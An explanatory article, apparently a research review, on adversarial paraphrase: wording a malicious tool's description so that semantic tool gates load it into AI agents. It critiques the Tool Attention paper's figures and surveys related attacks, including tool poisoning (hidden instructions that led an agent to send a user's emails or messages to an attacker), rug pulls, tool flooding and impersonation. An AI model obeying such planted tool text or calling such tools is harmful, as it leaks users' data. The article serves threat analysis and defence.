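# Adversarial paraphrase against semantic tool gating

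## How AI agents find and load tools

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for instance by searching a database or sending an email. Each such action is a tool, and an agent with access to hundreds of tools often loads only the few whose descriptions resemble the user's request. In an attack called adversarial paraphrase, someone publishes a harmful tool and words its description to resemble ordinary requests so that agents will load it. Sadani and Kumar named this threat in April 2026 in *Tool Attention Is All You Need*, where they proposed a semantic gate, a component that loads tools whose descriptions are similar in meaning to the request. They tested neither the attack nor the defence they suggested against it.

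### What a tool consists of

A language model only produces text. When that text is formatted as a tool call, the software around the model runs the corresponding program and adds the result to the model's context, which is all the text the model receives as input on a given turn.

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for discovering and calling tools on external servers. In their July release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026), its maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. The weather tool below is an example from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026).

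| Part | In the weather example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Name | get_weather | Identifies the tool in a call |
| Description | "Get current weather information for a location" | Tells the model what the tool does |
| Parameters | One required text field, "location", with the note "City name or zip code" | Tells the model what to fill in |

A tool's schema is its full machine-readable definition, including the parameters and their descriptions. The provider who runs the server writes all of it. The model does not see the program behind the tool, so it chooses a tool by comparing the user's request with the provider's text. Even when every provider is honest, the wording affects which tool the model chooses. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* lists wrong tool selection among the most common failures, especially between tools with similar names,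 such as "notification-send-user" and "notification-send-channel". Because the model reads the whole schema, a provider can also plant instructions in it that steer the model even if the tool is never called. This attack is called tool poisoning.

A provider may add annotations, which are hints about behaviour such as "this tool only reads data". Anthropic, for example, lets tools with the read-only hint run in Claude without asking the user each time. MCP requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

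### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an agent for the weather in New York. The agent application's MCP client, which communicates with servers, sends a "tools/list" request to the weather server, and the server returns the definitions of its tools. The client adds those definitions to the model's context alongside the user's question. The model selects get_weather and writes a call with "New York" as the location. The client sends the call to the server as a "tools/call" request, and the server runs its code and returns the text "72°F, partly cloudy". The client adds that text to the context, and the model answers the user.

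Model Context Protocol describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and invoke them on its own, though the standard recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call. No message in the exchange establishes that a tool such as get_weather does what its provider claims. A server may also change its tools and notify clients when it does, so the text a model reads may differ from the text someone reviewed earlier.

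### Why agents do not load every schema

Putting every tool definition in the context works for a handful of tools but quickly becomes expensive as more are added. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers pay for tokens and have limited room for them. Anthropic counted about 55,000 tokens in the definitions of 58 tools from five common servers, before the user had typed anything. Slack's 11 tools alone took about 21,000 tokens, or about 1,900 each. Internally, Anthropic had seen definitions take up 134,000 tokens.

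Loading every tool upfront also hurts accuracy. In Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries, loading tools on demand raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 49% to 74% and Claude Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%. Both models are now old, and the stronger one gained much less, so the accuracy benefit may be shrinking as models improve. Still, in its *Tool search tool* documentation, which covers models as recent as Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic says tool choice degrades at 30 to 50 tools and recommends tool search once an agent has ten or more.

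The usual remedy has two steps, retrieval and selection. Software first picks a few candidates from the catalogue, then the model reads them and decides which to call, if any. *ToolFlood* (Jawad and Brunel, 2026) formalises this. Let *T* be the catalogue, *q* the user's request and *m* the text describing a tool. An embedding function φ turns *q* and each *m* into lists of numbers, and a similarity function *s* scores each tool by comparing φ(*q*) with φ(*m*). Retrieval returns the *k* tools with the highest scores. The model receives the request and those *k* tools, and it either picks one and fills in the parameters or answers without a tool.

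If retrieval returns five tools (*k* = 5) from a catalogue of 500, the model cannot choose any of the other 495 for that request. A retrieved tool's code runs only if the model chooses that tool, but the tool's text is in the context before the model chooses.

### Matching by meaning

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed by a model trained so that texts of similar meaning get similar lists. Real embeddings run to hundreds or thousands of numbers, and no single number has an obvious interpretation. The usual way to compare two of them is cosine similarity, which measures how closely they point in the same direction:

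cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products. The denominator multiplies their lengths, where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions.

This example uses invented embeddings with only two numbers each. The question about New York is (4, 3), the weather tool's description is (3, 4), and the description of a tool that sends invoices is (4, −3). Each has length 5. The question's similarity to the weather tool is (4×3 + 3×4) / (5×5) = 24/25, or 0.96, and its similarity to the invoice tool is (4×4 − 3×3) / 25 = 0.28. A retriever that returns only the most similar tool would therefore return the weather tool. Doubling every number in an embedding would not change these similarities,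 because they depend only on direction.

Older search methods compare words. BM25, a standard search-engine formula, scores a text by which of the query's words it contains, giving rare words more weight. A regular expression, or regex, is even cruder and just finds texts that contain a given pattern of characters. If a user asks, "Should I take an umbrella to Boston tomorrow?", BM25 would give a weather tool described as "Get current weather information for a location" a score of zero, because the two texts share no words. A good embedding model would probably place them fairly close together, because people who ask about umbrellas are usually asking about rain.

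### What products do now

Anthropic's tool search comes in a regex version and a BM25 version. A developer supplies every tool definition but marks most of them for deferred loading, up to 10,000 per request. Claude's context starts with the search tool and the few unmarked tools. When Claude needs another tool, it writes a query, and Anthropic's servers compare it with the names, descriptions, parameter names and parameter descriptions of the deferred tools. By default, the search returns at most five matches. The system expands these into full definitions, and Claude chooses among them.

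Neither built-in version compares embeddings. A developer who wants that has to write a custom search tool, which Anthropic supports with a worked example. Word matching is less limiting in practice than the umbrella example suggests, though, because Claude writes the search and can turn a question about umbrellas into a search for "weather". The search tool then compares Claude's phrase with the tool descriptions, whereas the kind of retriever Jawad and Brunel describe can compare the user's own words.

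Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, turns on tool search by default, except with some models and hosting platforms. Loaded tools stay in the context until the SDK condenses the messages in which the agent found them. A tool that matched one request can therefore still be in the context when the user has moved on to something else.

OpenAI's *Tool search* describes a different design for GPT-5.4 and later models. The model receives the name and description of each individually deferred function from the start, so search mostly holds back the parameters. For functions grouped under an MCP server, the model at first receives only the server's name and description. In the hosted form, the model requests a group and OpenAI returns the loaded tools in the same response. In the other form, the developer's application looks up the tools by any method the developer chooses, and OpenAI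 advises developers who add tools this way to validate the schemas and expose only trusted definitions.

Some products also match tools by meaning. GitHub built what it calls embedding-guided tool routing for its coding assistant, Copilot Chat, which can reach hundreds of tools over MCP from VS Code. AWS offers semantic search over the tools behind its AgentCore gateway. A plugin for that gateway, documented in Strands Agents' *Amazon AgentCore Tool Search*, infers what the user wants from the conversation and loads only the tools that match. This plugin is among the closest of these products to a semantic gate.

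Whatever search method agents use, developers who want their tools found have an incentive to write descriptions that match likely searches. Anthropic sensibly recommends using keywords in descriptions "that match how users describe tasks", but a dishonest provider can follow the same advice.

### What happens to the text once it is loaded

Large language models are generally transformers, neural networks built around an operation called attention. For each token, attention assigns a weight to every token the model may draw on, normally the token itself and those before it. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and the model uses them to take a weighted average of information from those tokens. It repeats this operation many times in parallel and across many layers. While the model writes a call to get_weather, some of the weight falls on the user's question, some on that tool's description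 and some on the text of other loaded tools. A large weight shows where one of these operations drew its information, but it does not prove that the token caused the model's decision.

### Who can publish a tool

The official MCP Registry is a public list of servers that has been in preview since September 2025. Its maintainers described the entries at launch as "self-reported information" (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The Model Context Protocol's current rules require providers to log in with a GitHub account or prove control of an internet domain before publishing there. This ties a server's name to an account or domain but does not verify that the server does what the provider wrote.

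The registry stores information about servers and points to code hosted elsewhere. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, it leaves security scanning to the sites that host the code and to the marketplaces that build on its list. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* says to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". Maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that do not function, but they leave up servers that have security vulnerabilities or duplicate others. Their examples of spam include a server whose description is full of marketing copy and whose implementation is unrelated to it. A mismatch between text and behaviour can therefore be grounds for removal, but only once the server is public and someone has noticed the mismatch.

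The registry entry describes the server as a whole, but the individual tool descriptions come from the server's response to "tools/list". A reviewer could read the entry carefully and still not see the text that a retriever will match.

Smithery, a marketplace for MCP servers, asks a provider for the server's public web address and scans the server to collect its tools for the listing page. If the scan fails, the provider can supply that information in a file. Smithery verifies official vendors after publication. Jawad and Brunel conclude that open catalogues like this require only a free account or a cheap domain, don't vet identity, and by default don't review content in advance. They add that operators typically deal with abuse only after an agent has used the entry.

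The directories that AI companies run for their own assistants are stricter. Anthropic automatically scans each submission for compliance with its policies and rejects descriptions that contain hidden instructions or interfere with Claude's use of other tools. It also requires descriptions to match what the tools do, but its reviewers test every tool only in listings that reach the "Verified" label; the default label is "Community". OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require publishers to verify their identity and forbid text that steers the model toward one plugin over another. They also forbid descriptions that recommend "overly broad triggering" beyond the plugin's purpose, which is the closest of these rules to a ban on adversarial paraphrase. Directory rules protect users only when they use tools from the directory, and Anthropic also lets users connect Claude to an MCP server outside its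 directory by entering the server's address.

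## How a semantic gate decides which tools to load

A plain retriever always returns *k* tools, even when nothing in the catalogue suits the request. A semantic gate also sets a minimum score, so it may load fewer than *k* tools, or none. Sadani and Kumar (2026) describe one such gate, Tool Attention, in *Tool Attention Is All You Need*. They designed it mainly to cut the tokens that tool definitions take up, and they claim that it also keeps poisoned descriptions away from the model.

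The name is an analogy with attention in transformers. Chen (2026) points out in *Looking Is Not Picking* that the gate acts before the model runs and does not measure the model's attention. It uses embeddings and some checks of the agent's state.

### From the user's message to the model's context

Tool Attention is middleware, meaning software that sits between the agent application and the model and edits each prompt before the model receives it. In advance, it stores a summary of each tool and uses a small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, to turn each summary into a list of 384 numbers. Each summary consists of the tool's name and a shortened description, ideally no longer than 60 tokens.

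When the user sends a message, the same embedding model converts that message into 384 numbers too. Developers can add a running summary of the conversation to the message first. Let *q* be the resulting text, *t* a tool and *m* the tool's summary. The tool's score is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which Sadani and Kumar call Intent-Schema Overlap (ISO):

ISO(*q*, *t*) = cos(φ(*q*), φ(*m*))

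Despite the name, most of the schema plays no part in the score, because the summary leaves out the parameters and their descriptions. The gate *g* then gives each tool a 1 or a 0:

*g*(*t*) = 1 if ISO(*q*, *t*) ≥ θ and the agent's state meets every precondition of *t*

*g*(*t*) = 0 otherwise

Here θ is the threshold, which Sadani and Kumar set at 0.28 in their main simulation. Of the tools that pass, the middleware keeps the *k* with the highest scores. These are the active set for the turn:

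*A* = top-*k* {*t* : *g*(*t*) = 1}

Preconditions are short Python functions that check the agent's current state. One might require that the user has granted write access to GitHub, and another that an earlier search has returned something. The result depends on the agent's own records, so a provider cannot change it by rewording a tool's description. But a precondition only establishes that the agent is ready to use a tool, not what the tool's code does.

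The middleware then promotes the tools in the active set by fetching their full schemas and placing them in the model's context for that turn. A tool selected on a summary of a few dozen tokens can therefore add several hundred tokens of text that the gate never scored. The middleware selects tools again at the next message, whereas Anthropic's Agent SDK keeps a loaded tool in context for longer.

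The model's context includes a summary of every tool on every turn, even tools that failed the gate. Sadani and Kumar call these summaries the summary pool. The pool gives the model information about tools whose schemas are absent, which helps if the gate has missed a useful one.

A model that sees only a tool's summary may still call the tool and guess its parameters. The middleware therefore checks each call after the model responds. If the tool is not in the active set, the middleware blocks the call and returns an error listing the available tools. The model can then pick one of those or ask the user for clarification. Calls to promoted tools go through, because this check only compares the tool's name with the active set.

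### A worked example

Suppose a user writes, "Email Dana tomorrow's weather for New York." The agent has four benign tools, the threshold is 0.28, and *k* is 2. The scores are invented.

| Tool | Summary | Score | Precondition |
|---|---|---|---|
| get_weather | Get the weather forecast for a city | 0.57 | None |
| send_email | Send an email to a contact | 0.46 | The user has signed in to email |
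| get_air_quality | Check the air quality in a city | 0.35 | None |
| create_invoice | Create an invoice for a customer | 0.14 | The user has signed in to billing |

If the user has signed in to everything, the first three tools pass the gate and create_invoice fails because its score is too low. The middleware keeps the two highest-scoring tools, get_weather and send_email, and promotes their schemas. The model can now look up the forecast and send it.

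Now suppose the email sign-in has expired. The score of send_email is still 0.46, but its precondition fails, so the gate gives it a 0. Ranking happens after the gate, so get_air_quality takes the free place and the active set becomes get_weather and get_air_quality. The model can still fetch the forecast and see the summary of send_email in the pool, but the middleware will reject any call to that tool.

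The middleware promoted the air quality tool, even though nobody had asked about air quality, because it was the best remaining match above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.40, it would have loaded only get_weather.

### What the simulation measured

Sadani and Kumar tested the gate on a synthetic catalogue of 120 tools from six servers modelled on common ones, such as GitHub, Slack and a database. The 500 synthetic tasks range from single requests to workflows of 15 to 40 turns, and each comes with a hand-written list of the tools it needs. Sadani and Kumar built the prompts a model would receive under Tool Attention and four alternatives, then counted the tokens.

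The figures for task success, latency and cost were projected from the token counts, not measured by running the tasks on live agents. The projections used published prices, published response times and other people's findings about how models perform with long contexts.

| Method | Tool tokens per turn (measured) | Task success (projected) | Median latency per turn (projected) | Cost per task (projected) |
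|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 120 schemas | 47,312 | 72% | 4.2 s | $0.21 |
| 30 tools chosen by hand | 11,865 | 58% | 3.8 s | $0.09 |
| Simple retrieval of ten schemas | 4,082 | 81% | 2.2 s | $0.04 |
| Command-line discovery, where the model asks for help text when it needs it | 480 | 88% | 2.4 s | $0.03 |
| Tool Attention | 2,368 | 94% | 2.0 s | $0.03 |

The baseline size is realistic. *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, sent 60 to 90 tools per request with MCP servers attached, which took up 44,000 to 65,000 tokens. Agents that already use tool search send much less, so they have less to gain from a gate.

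The projected success rates are weaker evidence. Sadani and Kumar measured how well each method retrieved the right tools, then used published curves, in which performance falls as context grows, to convert the results into success rates. A method that uses fewer tokens therefore gets a higher projected rate partly by assumption. Sadani and Kumar label these figures as projections and ask others to check them on live agents.

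Some of the paper's other numbers are harder to interpret. It reports that the middleware rejected a call on 2.3% of turns, and that in 78% of those cases the model recovered by choosing an available tool. Measuring this requires running a model, but the paper describes no live run that could have produced these figures.

### The 95% saving leaves out the summaries

The drop from 47,312 to 2,368 tokens is the 95% saving in the paper's abstract. Sadani and Kumar write that their count for Tool Attention covers both the summary pool and the promoted schemas, but their own figures contradict this. In an ablation, where they change one part of the system at a time, the summary pool alone takes 4,820 tokens, or about 40 per tool, which is more than twice the supposed total. The count almost certainly covers only the promoted schemas, since 2,368 tokens is very close to the size of six schemas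 at the catalogue's average of 394 tokens each.

With the pool included, Tool Attention uses 2,368 + 4,820 = 7,188 tokens per turn. The saving is then

1 − 7,188 / 47,312 ≈ 0.848,

or about 85%. This is still a big reduction, but it changes how the methods compare. Simple retrieval has no summary pool and uses 4,082 tokens, a saving of about 91%. Tool Attention would need roughly 76% more tool tokens than the simpler method it is supposed to improve on.

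The same omission probably affects another of the paper's measured results. Sadani and Kumar define effective context utilisation as the share of the context that is useful for the task, which excludes tool definitions and the system prompt. They report that Tool Attention raises it from 24% to 91%. Assuming a task of 15,100 tokens and a system prompt of 500 reproduces the values for the other four methods to within about one percentage point. On the same assumptions, 2,368 tool tokens would give a utilisation of 84%, and 7,188 would give 66%. The latency and cost projections also start from the token counts, so they are probably too favourable.

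### Why fewer tokens may not mean a much smaller bill

The summary pool is cheaper than its length suggests because of prompt caching. AI companies can store their processing of the start of a prompt and charge less when a later prompt starts the same way. Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Break the Cache* that caching cut the cost of research agents by 41% to 80%, depending on the model. The match must be exact, so changing the tool definitions prevents reuse of everything after them.

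The pool changes only when the catalogue does, so it is easy to cache. The promoted schemas can change with every message. Sadani and Kumar write that they place these schemas just before the user's message, so that little text comes after the change. Their pseudocode instead puts the schemas before the conversation history, so a new active set would mean reprocessing the whole history.

But a fixed list of all 120 schemas is easy to cache. In January 2026, according to Lumer and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost $3.00 per million ordinary input tokens and $0.30 per million cached ones. At those prices, a fully cached list of 47,312 tokens costs about 1.4 cents per turn. Tool Attention, with a cached pool and 2,368 tokens of new schemas, costs about 0.9 cents. It therefore saves 40% on tool definitions, ignoring the one-off cost of filling the cache.

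Sadani and Kumar's comparison is more favourable because they give the full list a cache hit rate of only 22%, against 84% for their own layout. They attribute the low rate to updates that change the tool list and break the cache. Such a low rate makes sense for a catalogue that changes constantly, but not for one that stays the same throughout a conversation.

Tests with live agents have since provided better evidence, although for a different system. In *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents*, Partee, Stevens and colleagues (2026) studied a product from Arcade.dev in which the agent describes a task and receives the five best-matching tool definitions. They compared it with a fixed list of 100 tools on multi-step office work, such as finding records in one application and updating another.

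| | Tool Attention against 120 schemas (projected) | Arcade's system against 100 tools (live agents) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | About 86% lower | 13.6% lower |
| Task completion | About 22 percentage points higher | No significant change |

Input tokens fell by 17% with OpenAI's Codex and by 40% with Claude Code. Some of the Claude Code reduction came from keeping large tool results out of the conversation, which the system also did in those runs. Codex succeeded in 276 of 327 sessions with the search system and 273 with the fixed list.

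Arcade's agents needed extra turns to search for tools, whereas Tool Attention selects them automatically. On short lookups with catalogues of 8 to 37 tools, searching increased input tokens by a median of 22%. These results therefore don't show exactly what Tool Attention would save, but they make the projected 22-point gain in task success look doubtful, at least for recent models. A gate is still clearly useful when the catalogue is too big for the context window, as Arcade's full catalogue of about 8,200 tools is.

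### Choosing the threshold and *k*

A low threshold lets in irrelevant tools and a high one shuts out useful ones. Precision is the share of loaded tools that are relevant, recall is the share of relevant tools that the gate loads, and F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Sadani and Kumar recommend calibrating the threshold once per deployment, using 100 to 200 requests paired with the correct tool. The developer tries every value from 0.10 to 0.50 in steps of 0.02 and keeps the one with the highest F1, typically between 0.22 and 0.32. Because each request is labeled only with the correct tool, this procedure fits the threshold to relevance alone.

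Setting the threshold too high reduces projected success more than setting it too low. Lowering it from 0.28 to 0.15 raised the schema tokens from 2,368 to 3,270 but reduced projected success by only 0.3 percentage points. Raising it to 0.40 cut the tokens to 1,480 but reduced projected success by 6 points. Developers who trust these projections have a reason to prefer loading too many tools over loading too few. Sadani and Kumar similarly advise a generous *k* of 8 to 12, with the threshold removing poor matches.

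*Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (Mudunuri, Wan et al., 2026) measured how recall and precision change with *k*, the fixed number of tools a retriever returns. The test used 140 requests and 121 tools from five MCP servers. Raising *k* from three to ten increased recall from 59.6% to 90.6% but cut precision from 57.6% to 26.5%, so nearly three quarters of the tools loaded at *k* = 10 were irrelevant to the request. A threshold can remove some of these, and Tool Attention promoted only about six tools per turn on average with *k* set to 10.

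A threshold is also specific to one embedding model. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared six models on pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. The models ranked the pairs about equally well, but their scores fell in very different ranges. A threshold of 0.8 accepted 26.9% of the pairs with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the model in Tool Attention, and 84.5% with gte-base. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) reports that random pairs of user queries had an average similarity of about 0 with MiniLM and between 0.69 and 0.76 with gte-base. If a developer switched to gte-base and kept the threshold at 0.28, nearly every tool would probably pass, and the gate would work like a plain top-*k* retriever with preconditions.

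### Summaries that resemble requests

Even with a well-chosen threshold, the gate can only find tools whose summaries resemble what users write. *Multi-Field Tool Retrieval* (2026) describes a mismatch between requests, which are often broad and ambiguous, and each tool's text, which is technical and covers one narrow function. Its method rewrites the request to look more like tool documentation, whereas Sadani and Kumar rewrite the summary to look more like a request.

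They advise describing a tool as "Search GitHub issues by label and assignee" instead of "Returns IssueList from GET /issues?labels=". They also recommend descriptive names. In their tests, a long name that spelled out a search of customer orders by date, status and amount did far better than "query_db".

Developers can automate the rewriting with Sadani and Kumar's program, which uses a language model to write new summaries from the tool definitions that servers return. The new summaries were 63% shorter on average and raised retrieval F1 by 8 points. Unlike the success rates, this gain did not depend on a projection, because computing F1 only requires comparing the selected tools with the correct ones. The program reads the provider's definition but not the tool's code, so if the definition misstates what the tool does, the new summary is likely to repeat the error in words closer to a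 user's request.

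## What adversarial paraphrase means

Under the heading "Adversarial paraphrase", Sadani and Kumar warn that an attacker might write a tool description to match benign queries, which are ordinary requests with no harmful intent. The gate would then reliably load the tool, and the tool could "execute its payload". They call this a genuine threat, though they did not test it. They recommend pairing the gate with MindGuard (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a monitor that uses the model's attention to look for tools with an abnormal influence on a call.

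They use the term in one other place, to point out that an adversarial paraphrase can't bypass a precondition such as a required sign-in. But simple tools such as a weather lookup often have no preconditions.

The idea is slightly older than the name. *SoK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, described "semantic masquerading" in February 2026, two months before Sadani and Kumar's paper. In this attack, an attacker writes a tool's metadata to overlap as much as possible with common queries, so that the tool displaces legitimate ones in the search results. Adversarial paraphrase doesn't require displacement, since a gate that loads up to ten tools can load the attacker's tool alongside the legitimate one.

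### Four conditions

Sadani and Kumar give no formal definition, but their two sentences imply four conditions:

1. An attacker writes the tool's description.
2. The attacker fits the wording to benign queries.
3. The gate loads the tool because of that wording.
4. A payload, the harmful part of the tool, then takes effect.

The user does nothing unusual, and the attacker needs no access to the agent. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026), a study of a closely related attack, assumes an attacker who cannot see the agent's model, system prompt or tool-selection method, or its users' queries. Such an attacker can still guess what people ask a weather tool, for example.

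The gate only scores tools in the agent's catalogue, so someone has to add the tool there first. According to *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), an attack succeeds only if the user installs the tool, the agent selects it, and its code is harmful.

To make "reliably" precise, researchers can measure the retrieval hit rate, which is the share of queries for which the attacker's tool is among those retrieved. For a tool *t*, a set *Q* of benign queries and the active set *A*(*q*) that the gate produces for a query *q*,

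hit rate = |{*q* ∈ *Q* : *t* ∈ *A*(*q*)}| / |*Q*|

Suppose 20 people ask about the weather in 20 different ways. A tool with a plain description reaches the active set for 11 of them, a hit rate of 55%. Rewording the plain description into a fitted one raises the count to 18, or 90%.

These invented figures depend heavily on the choice of *Q*. If *Q* included everything users ask the agent, such as requests for invoices and calendar entries, the hit rate would be much lower, because a description close to weather questions is usually far from invoice requests. A high hit rate therefore means little unless the researchers also report which queries they used.

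Consistency matters more in attacks on tool selection than in some other attacks on language models. *ToolTweak* (2025) notes that these attacks have to influence the agent across many queries, whereas a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to break its rules, succeeds once it gets past the defences.

The definition covers false descriptions as well as true ones, although the word "paraphrase" suggests a rewording that keeps the meaning. An attacker might describe the tool's real function in users' words, or describe a function that the tool lacks. The gate gives a description the same score whether or not it is true.

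### Two meanings of "payload"

Sadani and Kumar do not specify what the payload is. It could be text that steers the model towards other tools, or what the tool's own code does when the model calls it.

A payload in the text is a case of tool poisoning. The term comes from *MCP Security Notification* (2025), by the security company Invariant Labs, and refers to malicious instructions in a tool's description that the model can read but the user cannot see. Many applications show users only a simplified version of the description. In one of the company's demonstrations, the mere presence of a calculator tool caused an agent to send the user's emails to an attacker through a trusted email tool.

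Wang and colleagues distinguish two patterns of tool poisoning. Either the model calls a legitimate tool that has nothing to do with the user's request, or it calls the right tool with the wrong arguments. In both patterns the model never calls the poisoned tool, so a log of the agent's calls would list only trusted tools.

A payload in the code does nothing until the model calls the tool. Hu and colleagues list 13 harmful behaviours, including stealing credentials, deleting files and using up the computer's processing power. A tool installed on the user's device inherits the agent's privileges, such as access to the device's files, but it normally receives the user's prompt only if the model passes it as an argument. A tool on the provider's server can't access those files directly, but it still receives the arguments, and its result goes into the model's context.

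| | Payload in the text | Payload in the code |
|---|---|---|
| What it consists of | Instructions in the schema | Harmful actions by the program behind the tool |
| What has to happen after loading | The model follows the instructions | The model calls the tool |
| Which tool does the damage | Usually a trusted one | The attacker's own |
| Where a defender can look | The tool's text and its influence on the model | The program, its permissions and its behaviour |

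In both cases the attack has two stages, so the chance of harm on a given query is

P(harm) = P(the gate loads the tool) × P(the payload takes effect, given that the tool is loaded)

If the gate loads a tool for 90% of weather questions and the model calls it 40% of the times it is loaded, a payload in the tool's code will run for 36% of weather questions. A fitted description mainly raises the loading rate. It may also raise the calling rate, because the model also reads the description when choosing among the loaded tools.

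It is unclear which kind Sadani and Kumar had in mind. "Execute" suggests code, since a description cannot run. But elsewhere they use "payload" for the malicious text in a set of poisoned descriptions, and they want MindGuard to watch "newly promoted schemas", which are also text. They may not have considered the difference.

The ambiguity matters because the two kinds of payload call for different defences. If the payload is text, a defender can screen schemas for instructions or monitor whether an uncalled tool has influenced a call. If the payload is code, the schema may be harmless, and the defender has to examine or restrict the program. Wang and colleagues exclude the execution of malicious tools from MindGuard's threat model, so Sadani and Kumar's proposed defence is designed only for text payloads.

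*Spoofing the Toolbox* assumes that the attacker wants a description indistinguishable from that of a benign tool with a similar function. Instructions planted in the description would work against that aim, so the attacker has a reason to put the harm in the code instead. A single tool could also contain both kinds of payload, and a defence against one would leave the other in place.

### How it differs from similar attacks

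Tool poisoning describes where the harm is, while adversarial paraphrase describes how the tool gets loaded. A poisoned description can be off-topic and still work on an agent that loads every schema. The calculator in Invariant Labs' demonstration had nothing to do with email. A semantic gate would probably exclude such a tool when the user asked to send an email, and Sadani and Kumar's security argument is most plausible in this case. If an attacker fits a poisoned description to benign queries, the attack is both tool poisoning and adversarial paraphrase.

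*Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2025) defines tool poisoning more broadly, to include subtle wording that biases the model's reasoning or choice of tools, even without an explicit command. Under that definition, many adversarial paraphrases would count as tool poisoning whatever the code does. The narrower definition, which requires instructions in the text, is more useful here because it keeps the two kinds of payload separate.

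Providers can also use wording to promote a harmless tool over its rivals. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models two tools with the same function and edited only one description. In some cases, the edit made the model use that tool more than ten times as often as the other. The tools carried no payload, so users lost little beyond a fair choice of tool. The test also involved no gate, because the model always had both tools in its context. Some of the effective edits praised the tool or mentioned that someone maintained it. Such additions may make a model more likely to choose a tool without bringing the description any closer in meaning to a user's request.

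MCP requires tool names to be unique within a server but not across servers, so two providers can both offer a tool called send_email. An attacker who copies a trusted tool's name exploits confusion about who provides the tool. In *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026) use the term tool-provider misbinding for the resulting failure, in which a request meant for a legitimate provider goes to an attacker's tool. They found it most often when the attacker combined an identical name with a fitting description and a compatible schema.

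Adversarial paraphrase does not require impersonation. The attacker's tool can have its own name and openly come from an unfamiliar provider, and the user may not have any particular provider in mind. Impersonation and adversarial paraphrase overlap when an attacker copies a good description word for word, because the copy will match requests exactly as well as the original. Checking the provider's identity would reveal that the copy is someone else's tool, but it would not block a new tool from an attacker who uses their real identity.

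A provider can also change a description after the user has approved it, which Invariant Labs calls a rug pull. The US National Security Agency gives an example in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026). Researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious one. The malicious server offered a benign description at installation and switched to harmful instructions after its second use, and the agent then exposed the user's messages. An adversarial paraphrase, however, can stay the same from the day the provider publishes it, so a client that only checks for changes would not detect it.

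Finally, an attacker can flood the search results with many tools. In the attack that Jawad and Brunel study, the attacker writes a set of descriptions so that, for each targeted query, malicious tools take all *k* places and the model never receives the schema of a valid tool. Adversarial paraphrase needs only one place. If *k* is 5, the attacker's tool can come fifth, as long as it also clears the threshold, and the user's usual weather tool may be right above it. A single well-worded tool may therefore leave the rest of the list almost unchanged, whereas flooding makes useful tools disappear.

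*Adversarial Paraphrasing* (Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate technique with nearly the same name, which rewords AI-written text so that detectors classify it as human. With eight detectors set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts, the method reduced the share of AI texts they caught by an average of 88%. Both techniques reword text to change an automated score, but the paper's work involves no tools or agents, so its results are not evidence about semantic gates.

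### Hard cases

Four borderline cases show what the definition includes. The table assumes that the side effect in the third case is deliberate.

| Case | An attacker wrote the description | Wording fitted to benign queries | Payload | Adversarial paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest tool with a well-fitted description | No | Yes | No | No |
| Harmless tool with an exaggerated description | No | Often | No | No |
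| Useful tool with a hidden harmful side effect | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Malicious tool that matches by accident | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Sadani and Kumar want providers of honest tools to write well-fitted descriptions. An attacker could use identical text, so neither the description nor its similarity score can show whether a tool is malicious. Rejecting tools that match unusually well would penalise the providers who had followed the advice most carefully and make the gate worse at its main job.

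**An exaggerated description of a harmless tool.** Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used an automated checker to compare the descriptions and code of 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers. It found mismatches in 9.93% of them, or about 1,900 tools, and overstated capabilities were a particularly frequent problem. In one of the paper's examples, the provider advertises a search of local and cloud files, but the code searches only local ones.

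An exaggerated description may get a tool loaded for requests it cannot fulfil, and users may receive incomplete answers, but the tool has no payload. If adversarial paraphrase included every exaggeration, the term would cover inaccurate documentation in general, much of which is unintentional, and the attack would seem far more common than anyone has shown it to be. A defender who looks for attacks by searching for mismatches between tools and their descriptions should expect to find many careless or outdated descriptions.

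**A useful tool with a hidden side effect.** Here the description can be accurate as far as it goes. Shi and colleagues define a mismatch in two parts, which makes the problem easier to see. Let *F* stand for a tool's functions and *E* for its effects on its surroundings, either as the provider describes them or as the code produces them. A tool is inconsistent if

*F*(described) ≠ *F*(actual), or *E*(actual) ⊈ *E*(described)

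The second part means that the description omits at least one of the tool's actual effects. In one of their examples, a weather tool returns the weather as described but also has undisclosed effects: it saves the city in a usage history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service.

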